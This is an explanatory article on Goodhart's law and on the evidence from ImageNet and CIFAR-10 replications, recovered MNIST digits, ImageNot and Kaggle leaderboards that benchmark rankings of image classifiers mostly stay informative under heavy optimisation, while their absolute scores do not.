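# Evidence that some metrics stay informative under sustained optimisation

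## What it means for a metric to survive optimisation

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people turn it into a target. It now comes up in arguments about school tests, hospital waiting times and artificial intelligence. The goal is something people want but find hard to measure, such as good teaching. The metric, or proxy, is something easier that they measure and reward instead, such as exam marks. Optimisation pressure is the amount of selection, effort and search that goes into raising the metric. The worry is that the metric will rise without any progress towards the goal.

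Whether Goodhart's law has exceptions is an empirical question, though people often quote it as if it had none. In a few cases, researchers have compared a heavily optimised metric with something its optimisers were not working on. For example, they have compared image-recognition software's benchmark scores with its accuracy on newly collected pictures, and car crash ratings with deaths on the road. These comparisons need careful interpretation, because a score can be badly wrong in one respect and still quite reliable in another.

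### From a remark about money to a proverb

In the early 1970s central banks began using monetary targets to guide policy. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting the money in an economy) that had until then had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart describes this history in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a blog. He writes that the oil shock and a property boom and bust might explain some of the decline, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that banks had chosen as targets.

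At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He also made a much weaker claim. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) quotes him as writing that if policy changed, relationships estimated from the past would have "no guarantee of their exact continuation". Steele suspects that Goodhart overstated the famous version for effect.

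There is also a statistical reason to expect some of what Goodhart saw. When a bank compares several aggregates and picks the one with the best record, that record is partly luck, so we should expect the chosen aggregate to decline more than the others even if nobody tries to control it. The episode alone cannot show how much of the breakdown was due to this effect and how much was a response to control.

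*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) points out that the American social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have described the problem before Goodhart. Campbell's law says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, an experiment in Texarkana, contractors earned their fees from pupils' gains on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell called his own laws pessimistic, but he did not think that every indicator was equally exposed. He thought achievement tests could still be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching aimed at general competence. He also named two official statistics, the census and the cost-of-living index, that seemed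 relatively immune to distortion, and wanted researchers to find out why.

Writers on accountability restated Goodhart's law two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, put it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on audit in British universities, wrote the version most people know, that once people make a measure their target, it "ceases to be a good measure". Wolf went further in a talk on educational assessment, saying, "Any measure used for control becomes unreliable."

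Goodhart's remark in Sydney was narrower than these popular versions. He said that a regularity, meaning a relationship between two quantities, tends to collapse when an authority tries to exploit it. The popular versions turn this tendency into a certainty, replace the relationship with the measure itself, and extend the claim from central banking to everything. They also leave unclear what has gone wrong with a measure that stops being "good". Strathern's own example was the upper-second degree at British universities, which distinguishes less between students the more they come to expect one. That is a complaint about saturation, where nearly everyone scores near the top, and it could be true even if every one of those students had earned the degree.

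It helps to split the pessimism in two. On the strong claim, every metric that becomes a target ends up useless as a guide to the goal. On the weak claim, every such metric loses some of the information it carried. One counterexample would refute the strong claim: a metric that people chased hard for years and that still separates better from worse. The weak claim is much safer. It is also much less alarming, since a metric can lose a little and remain the best guide anyone has. (The same two adjectives have another use in the mathematical literature. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the metric too far is merely useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.)

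### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a metric and a goal can diverge. It builds on an earlier post by Garrabrant, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which explains most of them with examples from basketball.

*Regressional* failure requires only an imperfect metric. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who picks players by height alone also selects for everything that makes people tall without making them good at basketball. Garrabrant supposes that the best player is only 6′3″, and that a random seven-footer would probably not be as good. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable that any inexact metric will diverge from the goal among the highest scores.

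*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the original relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A scout could not have predicted this from the heights and skills of ordinary basketball players. Similarly, a wind gauge can read too low in winds stronger than its designers planned for.

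*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the metric directly instead of through the goal. In Steele's example, wedding ring sales predict weddings, and weddings predict births, so a government might try to slow population growth by restricting ring sales. But couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The correlation between rings and births was real, but it depended on customs that people could easily drop.

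*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims. Once scouts select on height, aspiring professionals have a reason to lie about how tall they are. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Adversaries usually work through one of the other three mechanisms, for instance by changing the metric directly. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats adversarial failure as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. This fits the history, since the people and banks whose money the authorities were counting could change their behaviour in response.

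*Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that when regressional error is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best bet. Its true value will be lower than its score, but the metric can stay useful under heavy optimisation. Under the other three mechanisms, the highest-scoring option can be a poor one, and searching harder can make things worse. Gaming, which means raising the metric by means that do not serve the goal, belongs mostly to the causal and adversarial kinds.

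### Order, level and change

Whether a metric is still useful depends on what it is used for. Someone choosing between candidates needs it to be *informative in order*, meaning that a higher score still tends to go with a better result on the goal. Someone deciding whether a candidate is good enough also needs it to be *informative in level*, meaning that the score still matches the value an independent check would give. For example, software that scores 95 per cent on a test should be right about 95 times in 100 on new cases of the same kind. A minister who wants to know whether schools are improving needs the metric to be *informative in change*, meaning that a rise in the score still goes with improvement on the goal.

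A metric can have one of these properties without the others. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy gets the level wrong but the order and change right. Now suppose every pupil gets the same exam coaching, which adds ten marks to each score without improving understanding. The exam still ranks the pupils correctly, but their marks and the rise in marks since last year are both ten too high.

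The metric alone cannot show which of these properties it has kept, because its score would rise whether the goal was improving or people had found other ways to raise the score. Telling these apart requires an independent measurement of the goal, one that the optimisers were not rewarded for raising and did not tune their work to. Campbell described some American police departments that lacked such a measurement and were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime, and outsiders could hardly catch them because there was no independent record of complaints.

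The units of a check partly determine what researchers can test with it. To test order, they need a check that ranks the same candidates. To test level, they need one that uses the same scale as the metric. New exam questions from the same examiners can meet this requirement, but a count of road deaths cannot, because no number of deaths corresponds to four stars. Even on a shared scale, the comparison can mislead, because a harder new exam will lower everybody's marks even if nobody gamed the old one. To test change, researchers need results from the check on at least two dates, and the check must have stayed the same in between.

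### A metric that measures and a target that helps

Discussions of Goodhart's law often confuse whether a metric still measures what it was meant to measure with whether setting the target did any good. These questions correspond fairly well to the two halves of Campbell's law: the indicator may become unreliable, and the activity it monitors may get worse, but either can happen without the other.

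Suppose a city publishes hygiene grades for restaurants. The dirty kitchens clean up, and within a few years nearly every restaurant has an A. The grades now do little to show which kitchens are cleaner, so by Strathern's standard they are no longer a good measure, even though the scheme has achieved its purpose of reducing illness among diners.

Suppose a ministry pays schools for marks in arithmetic, and the pupils do learn arithmetic, as a fresh test would confirm. If teachers took the hours from history and science, the pupils may have lost more than they gained. Neglecting unmeasured work in order to raise measured work is called effort substitution. The marks would still measure arithmetic accurately, but they might no longer be a good guide to education as a whole. It is therefore important to specify the goal before asking whether a metric has survived optimisation.

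According to Changelog's summary of an essay by Cedric Chin, people pressed to hit a number can improve the system, distort the system, or distort the data. Distorting the data ruins the metric. Distorting the system may do damage elsewhere even if every figure is correct. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a less harmful case, in which a teacher trains pupils in the general skill of taking tests. Scores on two different tests were correlated partly because some pupils had this skill and others lacked it. Once everyone has it, the correlation is likely to fall, but the pupils are not necessarily worse off.

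The two questions also call for different evidence, so a study can answer one very well without addressing the other. Researchers can find out whether a metric still measures what it was meant to measure by applying an independent check to the people or products that were scored. To find out whether the target helped, they need to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by comparing the results with those of schools or hospitals that had no such target.

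### The best of a thousand candidates

Some arithmetic makes the difference between order and level concrete. Give each candidate a true value V and a score M, where M = V + E and E is error. Manheim and Garrabrant use much the same set-up for the regressional case. Assume that V and E are independent, that both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that both average zero. Then the expected true value of a candidate with score M is

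E[V|M] = M · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

E means "expected value", and var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation (sd). The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If half the variance is error, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If sd(V) = 1 and sd(E) = 0.5, the scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12, so the top scorer out of 1,000 scores about 3.6. The fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the winner's true value is about 2.9, a little below its score. If sd(E) = 2 instead, the variance is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24. The winner then scores about 7.2, but the fraction is 0.2, so its true value is about 1.4.

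The score of 7.2 overstates the person's true value by a factor of five. Choosing by the score was still sensible, because a random pick would have had an expected value of zero, and even choosing by a perfect metric would have yielded only about 3.2.

More optimisation pressure, in this model, simply means a search through more candidates:

| Candidates | Winner's score, sd(E) = 0.5 | True value | Winner's score, sd(E) = 2 | True value |
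|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

A wider search increases the gap between the winner's score and its true value, but it also finds a better winner. With the larger error, going from 1,000 candidates to 100,000 adds about 2.6 to the winning score and about 0.5 to the true value, so each extra point of score corresponds to about a fifth of a point of real improvement.

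The metric also still tends to rank candidates correctly. If two candidates are picked at random, the one with the higher score is actually better about 85 per cent of the time with the smaller error and about 65 per cent of the time with the larger. The metric is less useful for telling candidates apart near the top. The correlation between score and true value across all candidates is 0.89 with the smaller error and 0.45 with the larger, but it drops to about 0.53 and 0.15 among the top 1 per cent of scorers.

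These numbers bear on a dispute about whether regressional error belongs under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that it does not, because height was a decent but imperfect measure of basketball ability to begin with and gets no worse at the upper end if taller players are still better on average. Manheim does count it as a problem with metrics, because the correlation is weaker among high scorers alone. Both are right in the model. An extra point of M predicts the same increase in V at the top as in the middle, but the top scorers lie close together, so the same amount of error changes their ranking more. This does not hurt a buyer choosing between an excellent product and an average one. The score is little help in choosing between the two best products, but that was already true before anyone made it a target.

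The level of the score needs correcting. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional error as seemingly the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes". Here that means multiplying the score by 0.8 or by 0.2, but one has to know which. Measuring the winner again, with a new, independent error of the same size, avoids this problem. The second score will average 1.4 where the first was 7.2, because the new error played no part in the choice of winner. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using one proxy for optimisation and another, with an independent error, to find out how good the result is. Machine learning researchers do the same when they set some data aside for testing.

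### Where real cases may depart from the model

The model is kind to metrics, and each of its assumptions can fail.

Candidates' scores can differ in how much error they contain. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normal, and true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have standard deviation 0.5 for some candidates and 2 for others, and nobody knows which candidates are which. A candidate from the precise group who scores 3 has an expected true value of 2.4, while one from the noisy group who scores 4 has an expected true value of only 0.8. The higher-scoring candidate is therefore expected to be worse, even though nobody has cheated. Noisy candidates will also be overrepresented at the top of the ranking, because large errors produce extreme scores.

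In this model, error is independent of true value. Gaming can break this assumption, since the candidates with the least merit may have the most to gain from inflating their scores. The fraction then becomes (var(V) + cov(V,E)) / var(M), where the covariance, cov(V,E), is negative if weaker candidates have the more flattering errors. The ranking reverses on average only if this covariance is below −var(V). With sd(V) = 1 and sd(E) = 0.5, that cannot happen, because the covariance cannot go below −0.5. With sd(E) = 2, it happens when the correlation between merit and error is below −0.5. So a metric whose errors vary less than the true values can be gamed quite a lot and still rank candidates the right way round on average, but a very noisy metric lacks this protection.

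It also keeps V and E fixed while the search goes on. That fits a buyer choosing among existing products, but not teachers or hospital managers, who respond to a target by changing what they do. Their response may raise V, as the target's designers hoped, or it may raise only E. The balance depends on whether the metric lies on the causal path to the goal and on how hard gaming is compared with real improvement. If everyone raises E by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the apparent improvement is false. If only some do, the ranking is distorted too.

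The model also assumes that one rule connects score and value, even at the highest scores, and that errors are rarely huge. Robert Wadlow is the counterexample to the first assumption. On the second, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error distribution, and that pushing the metric further can work against the goal when very large errors are common enough.

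## ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models on newly built test sets

Image classification is the task of naming what a picture shows. For most of the 2010s, researchers measured progress on it with two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They wanted software that recognises objects in new pictures, and their metric was accuracy, the percentage of pictures in a fixed test set that the software labels correctly. Thousands of papers reported attempts to raise accuracy on the same test pictures, so one would expect optimisation to have ruined the metric.

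CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet comes from a 2012 competition and has 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds. Researchers fit a classifier (or model) to one set of images, the training set, and then score it on others. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and ImageNet has 50,000 that are officially a "validation set", although most papers have treated them as the test set.

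Statisticians recommend leaving test data unused until the end of a project. But anyone could download these images and their labels, and researchers routinely tried many settings, kept the ones that scored best and published them for others to build on. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. That count excludes the many unpublished trials behind each paper.

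*Adaptive overfitting* is score inflation caused by repeatedly choosing models by their results on the same test set. Some of the chosen models score well partly because they happen to suit those particular pictures. To check for this, researchers can build a *fresh test set* by the original procedure after the classifiers already exist. It can reveal the inflation because nobody has chosen a classifier for its results on the new pictures.

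### Rebuilding the test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both benchmarks, using candidate pictures from the original sources. For CIFAR-10, they used a larger collection called Tiny Images and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals, since cars and mobile phones have changed in appearance.

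They also copied the labelling process. Paid students had labelled CIFAR-10, so two graduate students on the team followed the same instructions. For ImageNet, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and Recht and colleagues called the share who selected it its selection frequency. They then sampled ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test images, and removed any mistakes by hand. The new test sets had 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

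They tested more than 30 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on ImageNet. Most were neural networks that other groups had published over the previous decade. Here are some of the results, with accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
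| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every classifier was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain these drops, since the sampling error for 10,000 pictures is at most about one point either way. When classifiers were allowed five guesses per ImageNet picture, the best model's accuracy fell from 96 to 90 per cent, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress.

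The models' ranking hardly changed on the new test sets. The largest move in the table is NASNet's, from fourth to first, among a handful of models within half a point of one another. So after a decade of heavy reuse, accuracy on the original test sets still indicated which models were better, but not how accurate they would be on new data. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, this refutes the strong reading of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes useless as a guide once it is a target.

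### What a slope above 1 can rule out

Recht and colleagues also found that the new accuracies lay close to a straight line when they plotted them against the old ones:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The slope is the number of points a classifier gains on the new test for each extra point on the old one. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the slope were 1.63 to 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 for ImageNet, both entirely above 1.

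A hypothetical example shows why this counts against adaptive overfitting. Suppose an older classifier scores 80 per cent on the original test and a newer one scores 90. The newer one was developed after more rounds of tuning on the same pictures, so it has had more opportunity to overfit. If the older one drops to 70 on fresh pictures and the newer one's whole lead came from overfitting, the newer one would also drop to 70, and the slope would be 0. If half the lead came from overfitting, it might score 75, giving a slope of 0.5. The slope for ImageNet implies a score of about 81, which makes the lead slightly larger than it was on the original test, when overfitting should have shrunk it.

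There is a complication, because harder pictures can stretch the gaps between classifiers. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Each picture has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier has a skill s. It labels a picture of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Averaged over all the pictures,

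accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If the new pictures are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as before, every classifier's value inside the outer brackets falls by the same amount. The order stays the same, but the percentages fall unequally. A fall of 0.5 takes one classifier from 90 per cent to 78 and another from 80 to 63, so the lead grows from 10 points to 15 although neither classifier has changed. If two of the stronger classifier's original 10 points of lead came from overfitting, it would score 75 on the harder pictures, and the slope would be about 1.2, which is still above 1.

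A slope above 1 therefore rules out severe overfitting, in which later gains disappear, but mild overfitting is still possible. A more sensitive check is to undo Φ and compare how far newer and older classifiers fell on that scale. On CIFAR-10, the weakest and strongest classifiers in the table both fell by about 0.45. On ImageNet, AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell by 0.31 and PNASNet by 0.36. If PNASNet had fallen by only 0.31, it would have scored about 73.7 per cent on the new test instead of 72.2. So perhaps 1.5 points of its 26-point lead over AlexNet came from overfitting, though a wider spread of difficulty in the new pictures would have the same effect. This calculation depends on the model, which Recht and colleagues warn readers not to take as the true explanation.

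Comparing classifiers also cannot detect overfitting that inflated all their scores equally. Ruling that out requires explaining the overall drop in scores on the new test sets.

### Why every score fell

Recht and colleagues suspected that their new pictures were slightly harder than the originals. To see how much the choice of pictures mattered, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of Flickr photographs. The main version matched the original selection frequencies as closely as they could. The second used only pictures that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected. The third used the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class.

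| Version of the new test | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues had checked the labels in all three versions, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested (the standard type for images at the time), excluding AlexNet and a few others of similar strength. Accuracy on "ImageNet pictures" therefore has no single correct value unless someone specifies how to choose the pictures. In every version, models' accuracies on the old and new test sets still lay close to a straight line.

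This was puzzling because the matched version had about the same selection frequency as the original test (0.73 against 0.71), so it should have been about equally hard. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching itself had introduced a bias. With about ten workers per picture, selection frequency is a noisy measurement, and some of the many poor pictures in the Flickr pool got a high score by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The chosen coins look the same as trick coins that always land heads, until someone flips them again. The same regressional error inflates a winner's score, but here it affected the independent check.

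They had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original pictures and 80.7 for the new ones, so the new pictures were harder to recognise. After correcting for this, they estimated that 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop came from the bias. The other 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) could reflect further differences between the pictures, adaptive overfitting, or both. Unless those further differences made the new pictures easier, overfitting could have added at most about 3.6 points to the average score.

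The correction also lowered ImageNet's slope from 1.13 in their version of the analysis to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09 either way. The slope is therefore no longer clearly above 1, and a one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about one point on the new one. A smaller difference in difficulty between the tests should widen the gaps between classifiers less, so the lower slope is not new evidence of overfitting.

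### The lost MNIST digits

A cleaner check would use pictures that the original creators collected at the same time but kept hidden. Something close to this happened by accident with MNIST, a 1994 collection of handwritten digits. Its creators assembled 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the remaining 50,000 were lost. Meanwhile, hundreds of publications reported results on the 10,000.

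Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered the missing MNIST digits from the source scans. The exact procedure for cropping, shrinking and centring the scans had been lost, so they rebuilt it by trial and error, adjusting their software until its output matched the published training digits almost pixel for pixel. They then trained a range of classifiers on MNIST and compared the classifiers' errors on the released and the recovered digits.

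Error rates were slightly higher on the lost digits than on the released ones. LeNet-5, an early neural network, went from 0.82 per cent to 1.08. The best classifier went from 0.24 to 0.32, a rise of less than a tenth of a percentage point but a third more mistakes. Among ten classifiers whose results Yadav and Bottou list, only two neighbouring pairs changed places in the ranking, and the differences within each pair were well within the margin of error. The gap between the best and worst classifiers was also similar, at 2.7 points on the released digits and 2.9 on the lost ones.

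Even this split was not random. Nearly half of the released test digits came from 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, in one consecutive run, so the lost digits covered more people's handwriting. That may account for some of the extra errors. But both sets came from the same collection and were processed the same way, so any difference in difficulty is probably much smaller than with the new ImageNet pictures.

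Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings of classifiers should stay reliable for longer than their scores. When two classifiers are tested on the same digits, most of the luck affects both, and only the digits on which they disagree help to tell them apart. Suppose the first makes 200 errors in 10,000 and the second makes 170, with 40 digits that only the first gets wrong and 10 that only the second gets wrong. Even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons, we could be 95 per cent confident that the second is better, using the usual correction for repeated testing. By contrast, after only 50 experiments the first classifier's own error rate would be 2 per cent plus or minus 0.5, a range that includes the second's 1.7. This fits with *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, in which Mania, Miller and colleagues attribute test sets staying useful for so long partly to how alike the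 competing models are.

### Retraining on deliberately different pictures

All of these checks stay close to the original benchmarks. The new ImageNet pictures came from the same website, covered the same classes and went through the same kind of human labelling, and the classifiers had learned from the original ImageNet training pictures. The models' ranking might have survived only because little had changed.

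In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the size of ImageNet but changed nearly everything else. They chose 1,000 classes that do not appear in ImageNet, such as "cleats" and "batter", and took 1,000 pictures for each from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. Software selected the pictures by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the classes. No person checked the labels, and many are wrong. A neural network could tell whether a picture came from the new dataset or from ImageNet 97 per cent of the time.

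They then trained nine architectures (neural network designs), from AlexNet to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on the new pictures. This tests the research ideas that came out of ImageNet rather than the particular classifiers. Because they already knew how the architectures ranked on ImageNet, they could have unintentionally biased the results towards that ranking by tuning each network until it placed where they expected. To prevent this, they set the same tuning limit for every architecture in advance and widened the range of settings only when a network failed to train.

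The nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent on ImageNot, compared with 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet. The best architecture was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, but its lead in percentage points was 28 on ImageNet and about 20 on ImageNot. Whether the metric was also informative about improvement therefore depends on whether improvement is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Salaudeen and Hardt report a slope of 1.01 for the relative accuracies, but caution that it does not mean the same thing as the slopes in Recht and colleagues' study.

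This is strong evidence against the idea that a decade of work had produced designs suited only to ImageNet. Its main weakness is that Salaudeen and Hardt picked nine influential architectures, partly by checking which were available in popular software libraries. An architecture that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become popular, so it could easily be missing from the comparison.

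### Where the agreement weakens

A new test set made by the original procedure reproduces that procedure's flaws. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even when the picture shows several things. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues kept the original test pictures and replaced the labels. They used a varied group of classifiers to propose labels. Wherever the proposals disagreed with the official label, five people judged which of the proposed labels fit the picture. A classifier's answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

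Each extra point on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the classifiers tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. For example, Noisy Student, one of the best classifiers at the time, led the older NASNet by 5.8 points on the old labels and by 3.0 on the new ones.

Beyer and colleagues traced part of this to classifiers learning the biases of the labelling procedure. Pictures with the official label "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, both of which are ImageNet classes. A classifier that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30 per cent of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71 per cent of the time, so it had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. That raises the score without improving object recognition. Recht and colleagues' new test would not expose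 this, because their labelling procedure probably had the same biases.

Even so, in Beyer and colleagues' full list of 30 classifiers, only two pairs rank differently on the official and new labels, and the scores in both pairs are close. The metric became less reliable for measuring improvement, and by 2020 ImageNet gains among the top models overstated their progress by a factor of about two. The two best single classifiers also agreed with the new labels slightly more often than the official labels did (about 90.5 per cent against 90.0). This comparison may favour one of them, BiT-L, because it was among the models used to propose the candidate labels.

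The results are worse for tasks further from ordinary web photographs. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) examined six image datasets from practical applications. On four of them, architectures newer than VGG (2014) brought little or no progress, although they had continued to improve on ImageNet. The exceptions were photographs from wildlife camera traps, with a slope of 0.11, and microscope images of proteins, with a slope of 0.29. This can happen without adaptive overfitting, because an architecture can get better at recognising the kinds of objects in ImageNet without getting better at a particular practical task.

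For some purposes, higher ImageNet accuracy goes with worse performance. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) compared human ratings of how distorted a picture was with classifiers' measures of the distortion. Agreement rose with ImageNet accuracy up to a point and then fell, and it was highest for shallower networks and networks whose training had stopped early. *LOVM* (2023), which studied how to choose among models that link pictures with text, also found that a single ImageNet ranking misses changes in the models' order from one dataset to another.

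### Are rankings what benchmarks deliver?

Hardt generalises from this research in his essay and in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). He argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is the ranking of models, and that the scores themselves do not carry over from one dataset to another.

Model scores fell on every close replication, and for ImageNet the size of the drop depended heavily on how strictly the researchers selected the images. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, found another large drop when they recreated ImageNet from web captions. They attribute it to ImageNet's images being unusually stereotypical. So a ranking can identify the best of sixty classifiers for use in a car or a hospital without showing whether any of them is safe there.

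The evidence for rankings is also good, but it mostly concerns classifiers that differ by a clear margin. At the top of the ImageNet table, where competition was fiercest, a few tenths of a point separated first place from fourth, and the order changed. Hardt's conclusion may also understate how well the benchmarks measure improvement. Gains carried over nearly in full on the replications, which a ranking alone would not show. The later gains shrank substantially only with Beyer and colleagues' labels.

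A model that is better on ImageNet is also better on new pictures of the same kind and, when researchers retrain the architectures, on a large and varied collection like ImageNot. This did not hold for most of the practical datasets, so Hardt goes beyond the evidence when he writes in the Max Planck Institute essay that a model which is better on ImageNet is better elsewhere too. Salaudeen and Hardt note that an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and on several smaller datasets, but the models' ranking was less well preserved.

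He does not claim the same stability for language model benchmarks. ImageNet classifiers mostly learned from the same training pictures, but developers train language models on huge amounts of web text that outsiders cannot inspect. A weaker model may then rank higher only because its training text included more material resembling the test.

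## Kaggle leaderboards checked against sealed final scores

The replications of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 covered only two benchmarks, and the new pictures were harder than the old ones, which made overfitting difficult to isolate. Kaggle, a website that has hosted machine learning competitions since 2010, allows a cleaner check on many more tests. In a typical competition, the organisers hold back a second set of test items from the start and use it only for the final ranking.

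### Two leaderboards

A company, university or research group supplies the data and chooses how to score the results. Participants receive a training set with the correct answers and a test set without them. They upload a predicted answer for every test item. Kaggle has divided the test items into a public part and a private part, usually at random, and participants should not know which part an item is in.

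During a competition, Kaggle shows each submission's score on the public items and ranks the teams on a public leaderboard. Participants can change their models in response and submit again. After the deadline, Kaggle reveals the scores on the private items, which determine the winners.

Because the split is random, the public and private parts should be equally hard apart from chance, so a submission not tuned to the public items should score about the same on both. If months of tuning have inflated the public scores, they will be higher than the private ones. This comparison doesn't require collecting new data or matching its difficulty to the old.

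### Why theory predicted trouble

Suppose a test set has n items, and k models are all fixed before anyone sees a score. Each model has a true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result. The probability that at least one measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 10,000 items, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for a single model, 2.5 points for 10,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Testing more models widens the margin slowly because k appears only inside the logarithm.

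Kaggle participants revise their models after seeing their scores, so a later model may depend on quirks of the public test items. The formula no longer applies because it assumes models are fixed in advance. The worst-case error instead grows roughly like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. When k equals n, this is 1, or 100 percentage points, so the bound provides no useful guarantee.

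Blum and Hardt describe a simple way to produce errors that grow at this rate, which they call the boosting attack. Suppose every test question has a yes-or-no answer. The attacker does the following:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep each list that scores at least 50 per cent on the public leaderboard.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

The lists contain no knowledge of the subject, but each kept list matches slightly more than half of the public answers by chance, an average of about 50.4 per cent when there are 10,000 public items. The majority vote adds up these small advantages. If the attacker submits 10,000 lists and keeps about half, the majority vote will be right on about 71 per cent of the public items but still only about half of the private ones. The public score is therefore about 21 points too high, compared with a margin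 of 2.5 points for the same number of models fixed in advance.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test with 4,000 public and 8,000 private items. The public score kept improving with more submissions, while the private score stayed at chance. The attacker did not need to know which items were public. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was much too fine to hinder the attack. Its main protection was a limit on how often people could submit.

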